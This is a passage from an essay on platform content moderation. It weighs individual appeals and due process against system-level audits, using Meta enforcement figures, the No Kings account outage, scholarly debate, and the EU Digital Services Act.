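If an LLM moderator misreads quoted slurs, staff would have to correct the policy or the model, because there is no single entry to delete. They would then have to test the correction and run it on past removals that might involve the same mistake. People would still need to review doubtful cases, since the corrected model could restore real insults. All this is possible only if the platform still has the posts and its records of the decisions.

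Some losses cannot be repaired even when the platform acts within hours. In October, No Kings held protests focused on early voting before the midterm elections, and its Instagram account went offline that day at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. Legum puts the outage at about 90 minutes, though other reports describe a longer one, and No Kings could not post again until after 5 p.m. This was extremely fast by the standards of account appeals, but the organisers still lost most of the afternoon for which they had been building an audience.

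No Kings disputed Meta's explanation that unusually heavy activity had triggered its systems, saying it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta's spokesman then gave a different explanation, that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier rate. Meta did not answer when asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. That silence doesn't prove political interference, but an outside reviewer with access to Meta's logs could probably establish what triggered the systems and whether there was political interference.

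In a statement three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) warned that wrongful removals before an election can cause an "irreversible chill on political participation". They asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives selected accounts human review before a damaging decision. Adding No Kings would be a sensible precaution for an organisation planning a national event, but it would also give well-known groups a protection that a local campaign with 300 followers lacks. The Board criticised cross-check in 2022 for favouring Meta's business interests. A fairer version would let any group register a protest or vote in advance, so that no automated system could close its account on the day without a person checking first.

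## Can individual due process work at the scale of billions of decisions?

Notices, appeals, dispute bodies and lawsuits all start with one person contesting one decision. Some scholars doubt that any number of such cases can make a large platform accountable.

### The case against court-like process

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), by evelyn douek, argues that lawyers wrongly picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply written rules to one post after another and users appeal up a hierarchy. Regulators who share this picture keep adding individual rights, which she says produces "accountability theatre". She would rather regulate the choices companies make before anyone posts anything.

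One such choice is which mistakes to prefer. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), douek had already argued that enforcement at this scale is a matter of probability and always involves error. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), she gave the example of Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic, when enforcement also took down volunteer mask makers. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. An appeal could help one volunteer, but it couldn't change how strictly Facebook enforced the ban.

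Platforms also act on how accounts behave, for instance when several accounts harass someone together. A reviewer who sees only a single harmless post can't tell whether such a decision was right. The same would have been true of the No Kings account, which Meta said it had closed because of unusual activity.

Appeals also give a lopsided view of a platform's mistakes. According to douek, one of the Oversight Board's early reports showed 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's removed. She saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, adds in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022) that appeals tend to come from more privileged people, such as men, and that spammers and trolls file huge numbers of groundless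 ones.

Some failures produce no appeals. In Myanmar, Facebook's systems for finding hate speech couldn't read the text encoding that people used to incite violence, according to *The Problem of Platform Knowledge*. Facebook removed nothing, so it had no decision to explain.

Meta's recent record gives the systems argument some support. In January 2025 the company changed its enforcement to allow more speech, and by August it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Appeals could hardly have achieved a reduction that large. But a company also makes fewer mistakes when it removes less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. Individual users could not contest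 Meta's decision to accept more harmful content in return for fewer wrongful removals.

### How much human review would appeals need?

Suppose a platform takes 100 million actions a month and 1% of them are wrong. If 5% of the people it wrongs appeal, and nobody else does, it receives 50,000 appeals. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 4,170 hours, which is a month's work for 35 reviewers who each spend 120 hours on cases.

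People also appeal against correct decisions, though, and there are 99 million of those.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Wronged users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Appeals a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | None | 50,000 | 35 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 1.04 million | 722 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5 million | 3,472 |
| 9% | 5% | 1% | 1.36 million | 944 |

In these examples, the workload depends more on how often people contest correct decisions than on how often the platform is wrong.

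An error rate of 1% is optimistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company bases these estimates on samples of its actions. This avoids the bias of appeal statistics, but the estimates still rely on Meta's own interpretation of its rules.

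The assumed volume is somewhat low for Meta. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that the company counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. These figures imply at least 490 million removals in the quarter, or about 163 million a month. YouTube was removing about four billion comments a year when Keller wrote.

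Spending five minutes on each of the 7.3 million appeals Meta received in four weeks of February 2024 would have required about 5,100 reviewers. Keller put Facebook's moderation workforce at some 30,000 in 2022, so Meta could probably have given every appeal a short human review. An hour-long hearing for each appeal would have required about 61,000 reviewers.

The totals also overstate how many decisions involve disputed speech. Marketplaces account for most of the 3.8 billion statements in the EU's database, according to Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. Meta took action on just 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. About 790 people could have spent five minutes reviewing each piece that quarter, whether or not anyone appealed. The post about the bus therefore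 belongs to a category small enough for Meta to check by hand.

Keller warned that smaller companies, which have fewer resources, might moderate less to save money, or might close, which would leave users with fewer alternatives to the largest platforms. She suggested that reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer results than appeals.

If 1% of moderation decisions are wrong, reviewing 50,000 at random would find about 500 mistakes. Reviewing 50,000 appeals would find about 2,400 if wronged users appeal five times as often as others. Reviewing appeals therefore corrects more mistakes per hour, but random samples show the error rate, including in languages whose speakers rarely appeal. A sample of posts the platform left up would also show violations it had missed.

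### Why individual challenges still matter

Kate Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But she thinks douek presents a false choice, because individual decisions are part of the system. Discarding individual appeals could undo procedural protections that advocates took years to win. Klonick warns that audits and compliance reports can also become theatre, since people under closer observation may get better at hiding what they do. She considers it dangerous to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" in moderating speech.

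The best practical argument for individual challenges is that one successful challenge can expose a fault that harms thousands, because an error in an automated system affects everyone in the same position. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) supports this argument with a study of American agencies that had automated decisions on welfare and other matters. In Colorado, a programming error imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients who received Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

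Citron argues that courts misjudge the cost of challenging an automated decision if they consider only the case before them. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find out why a model misreads quoted slurs. That is too much to spend on one post, but if the correction prevents 200,000 wrongful removals, it costs 25 cents per post. The correction helps other users only if someone looks beyond the individual case, which Meta failed to do when hundreds of users won appeals over the Colombian police cartoon. In addition to individual challenges, Citron wants agencies to test their systems on hypothetical cases before launch and whenever a policy changes.

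Other arguments for individual process don't depend on accuracy. In 2004 the legal theorist Lawrence Solum argued that people bound by a decision should be able to take part in the proceedings, partly because no procedure avoids every mistake. He was writing about civil courts, but a banned user could make the same claim. Article 2(3) of the ICCPR promises a remedy to each person whose rights a state violates, and lowering the overall error rate doesn't provide one.

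This is a good reason to reject a purely statistical approach, though it doesn't require a hearing for every post. If a platform finds a fault and restores every post the fault affected, even people who never complained get a remedy. People still need a way to complain about faults the platform hasn't found.

### People who report threats

Giving due process to the person who posted something can delay protection for the person it targets. The journalist in the Oversight Board's June decision said the account holder had stalked her offline and harassed her from several accounts. If Meta had been required to hear his side before removing the bullseye images, they would have stayed up even longer. The Board cited a survey of women facing online attacks, including journalists, in which over 40% of respondents reported offline harm linked to the attacks, about twice the share in 2020.

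Appeals and reports can also compete for the same reviewers. Suppose a team can handle 40,000 cases a day and receives 36,000 appeals and 10,000 reports of threats each day. If it works in order of arrival, its backlog grows by 6,000 a day, and after ten days a new case waits a day and a half. If it takes threats first, it reviews them all on the day they arrive, but after ten days a new appeal waits two days, half a day longer than it would in order of arrival.

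Some users would exploit this by describing ordinary insults as threats. A platform could limit the damage by taking down the alleged threat and putting the accused user's account in read-only mode while a reviewer hears both sides. Read-only mode, which the Board suggested as a milder penalty than a ban, stops an account from posting for a set period. The target would get some immediate protection, and a wrongly accused user would lose a few days of posting instead of the account.

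The Board also wants platforms to share information about accounts that make credible threats. This could protect people whose harassers move from one service to another, as the journalist's did. But if the first platform is wrong, others may repeat its mistake, so a correction has to reach every company that received the original warning.

### Uneven errors by language

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) mention a leaked statistic about mistakes by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The statistic dates from about 2020 and comes from the documents released by Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee. Press reports in 2021 gave the figure, in loose wording, as 77% for non-violent Arabic content. It probably means that 77% of the Arabic content those algorithms deleted was non-violent, since it can't plausibly mean that Meta deleted 77% of all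 peaceful posts in Arabic.

Meta's latest overall error rate of 8% to 9% is far lower, but it combines every rule and language, so it doesn't show that Arabic speakers are now better off. If 1% of removals had an error rate of 77% and the rest had 8.3%, the overall rate would still be 9%.

Errors can also run in opposite directions in different languages. In 2022 BSR, working for Meta, assessed the company's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so the difference came partly from the company's choice of which classifiers to build.

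According to Kieran Maynard, the DSA's reporting template includes accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations a system finds) for each service and language, as well as the number of moderators by language. These figures could reveal both wrongful removals and missed abuse. But the template covers only the official languages of EU member states, which excludes Arabic and Burmese.

### More process for graver decisions

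One compromise is to give more process to people with more to lose. American administrative law works this way. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the person's interest, the mistakes an extra procedure would probably prevent, and the government's interests, including cost. Citron notes that people about to lose Medicaid can first have a full hearing with witnesses, while students facing short suspensions need only be told the accusation and given a chance to answer it. These rules bind government, so platforms can use them only as a guide.

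A graduated system might look like this:

| Decision | Before the platform acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Label or reduced reach | Regular tests of the model | Short notice and a quick second check |
| Removal of a post | Human review if the model is uncertain | Specific reasons and an appeal |
| Strike or temporary suspension | A check for earlier mistakes | An appeal that can also cancel earlier strikes |
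| Permanent ban | Human review of the whole record, with a temporary freeze if someone is in danger | Full reasons, a chance to reply, a new human reviewer and access to an outside body |
| Accusation of child exploitation | Immediate removal of the material; human confirmation before a permanent ban | Everything owed after a ban, plus correction of any report to the authorities |

Child exploitation is the hardest case. In her interview, douek suggested tolerating some automated errors there to spare moderators from viewing the material. That makes sense for removing an image, but much less for accusing a person, because a mistaken report could involve the police. Meta says it sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. If each report concerned a different account and a person spent 15 minutes on it, the work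 would take about 1,800 reviewers. There may be fewer accounts than reports. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish how many accounts they close under each rule, which would allow a better estimate.

The Guiding Principles support this order, because a ban or a false accusation is more serious and harder to undo than a label. But they can lead to a different result from *Mathews*. If only one accusation in 10,000 were false, human review might be too expensive under a cost-benefit test but would still be a high priority under a test of severity. A wrong label on ten million posts could also count as severe, but the sensible response would be to fix the model and remove the labels rather than hold a hearing for each post.

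Basing the level of review on the type of penalty can also overlook how a decision affects someone. Reduced reach may be trivial for a holiday photograph but serious for a candidate just before an election, and five minor strikes can add up to a ban. The platform should therefore offer a fuller review to people who show that a decision seriously affects them, and recheck old strikes before it closes an account. In the EU, the DSA bars fully automated decisions on complaints about reduced reach.

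### Risk assessments and audits

The DSA combines individual rights with supervision of the whole system. The largest platforms must assess their risks every year (Article 34), reduce those risks (Article 35) and undergo independent audits (Article 37). The audits also cover the duties to give reasons and handle complaints. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will respond to the recommendations.

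These duties can reach mistakes that no user has noticed, and auditors can use complaints to decide where to look. The European Commission can act on what it finds by fining a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover or by accepting binding commitments instead, as EU Law Analysis (2026) explains. It accepted binding commitments from Meta over its appeal forms.

The first rounds of assessments revealed little about how often moderation goes wrong. Platforms had to complete their first assessments in 2023, but the first reports they had to publish covered the 2024 cycle, according to Tremau's *DSA Database*. Platforms can omit confidential material from the public versions. A coalition of European civil society groups reviewed the public reports in 2025 and complained that they contained too little data to show whether the platforms' measures worked. The Commission may have seen more, but outsiders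 can't use these reports to compare error rates across platforms.

A more useful audit could investigate incidents like the one Meta reported for the last quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful actions for what Meta called "a very brief period". In its summary, Meta didn't say how many posts the bug affected or whether the company restored those whose owners never appealed. An auditor could ask about both, and about how long staff took to notice the rise in complaints.
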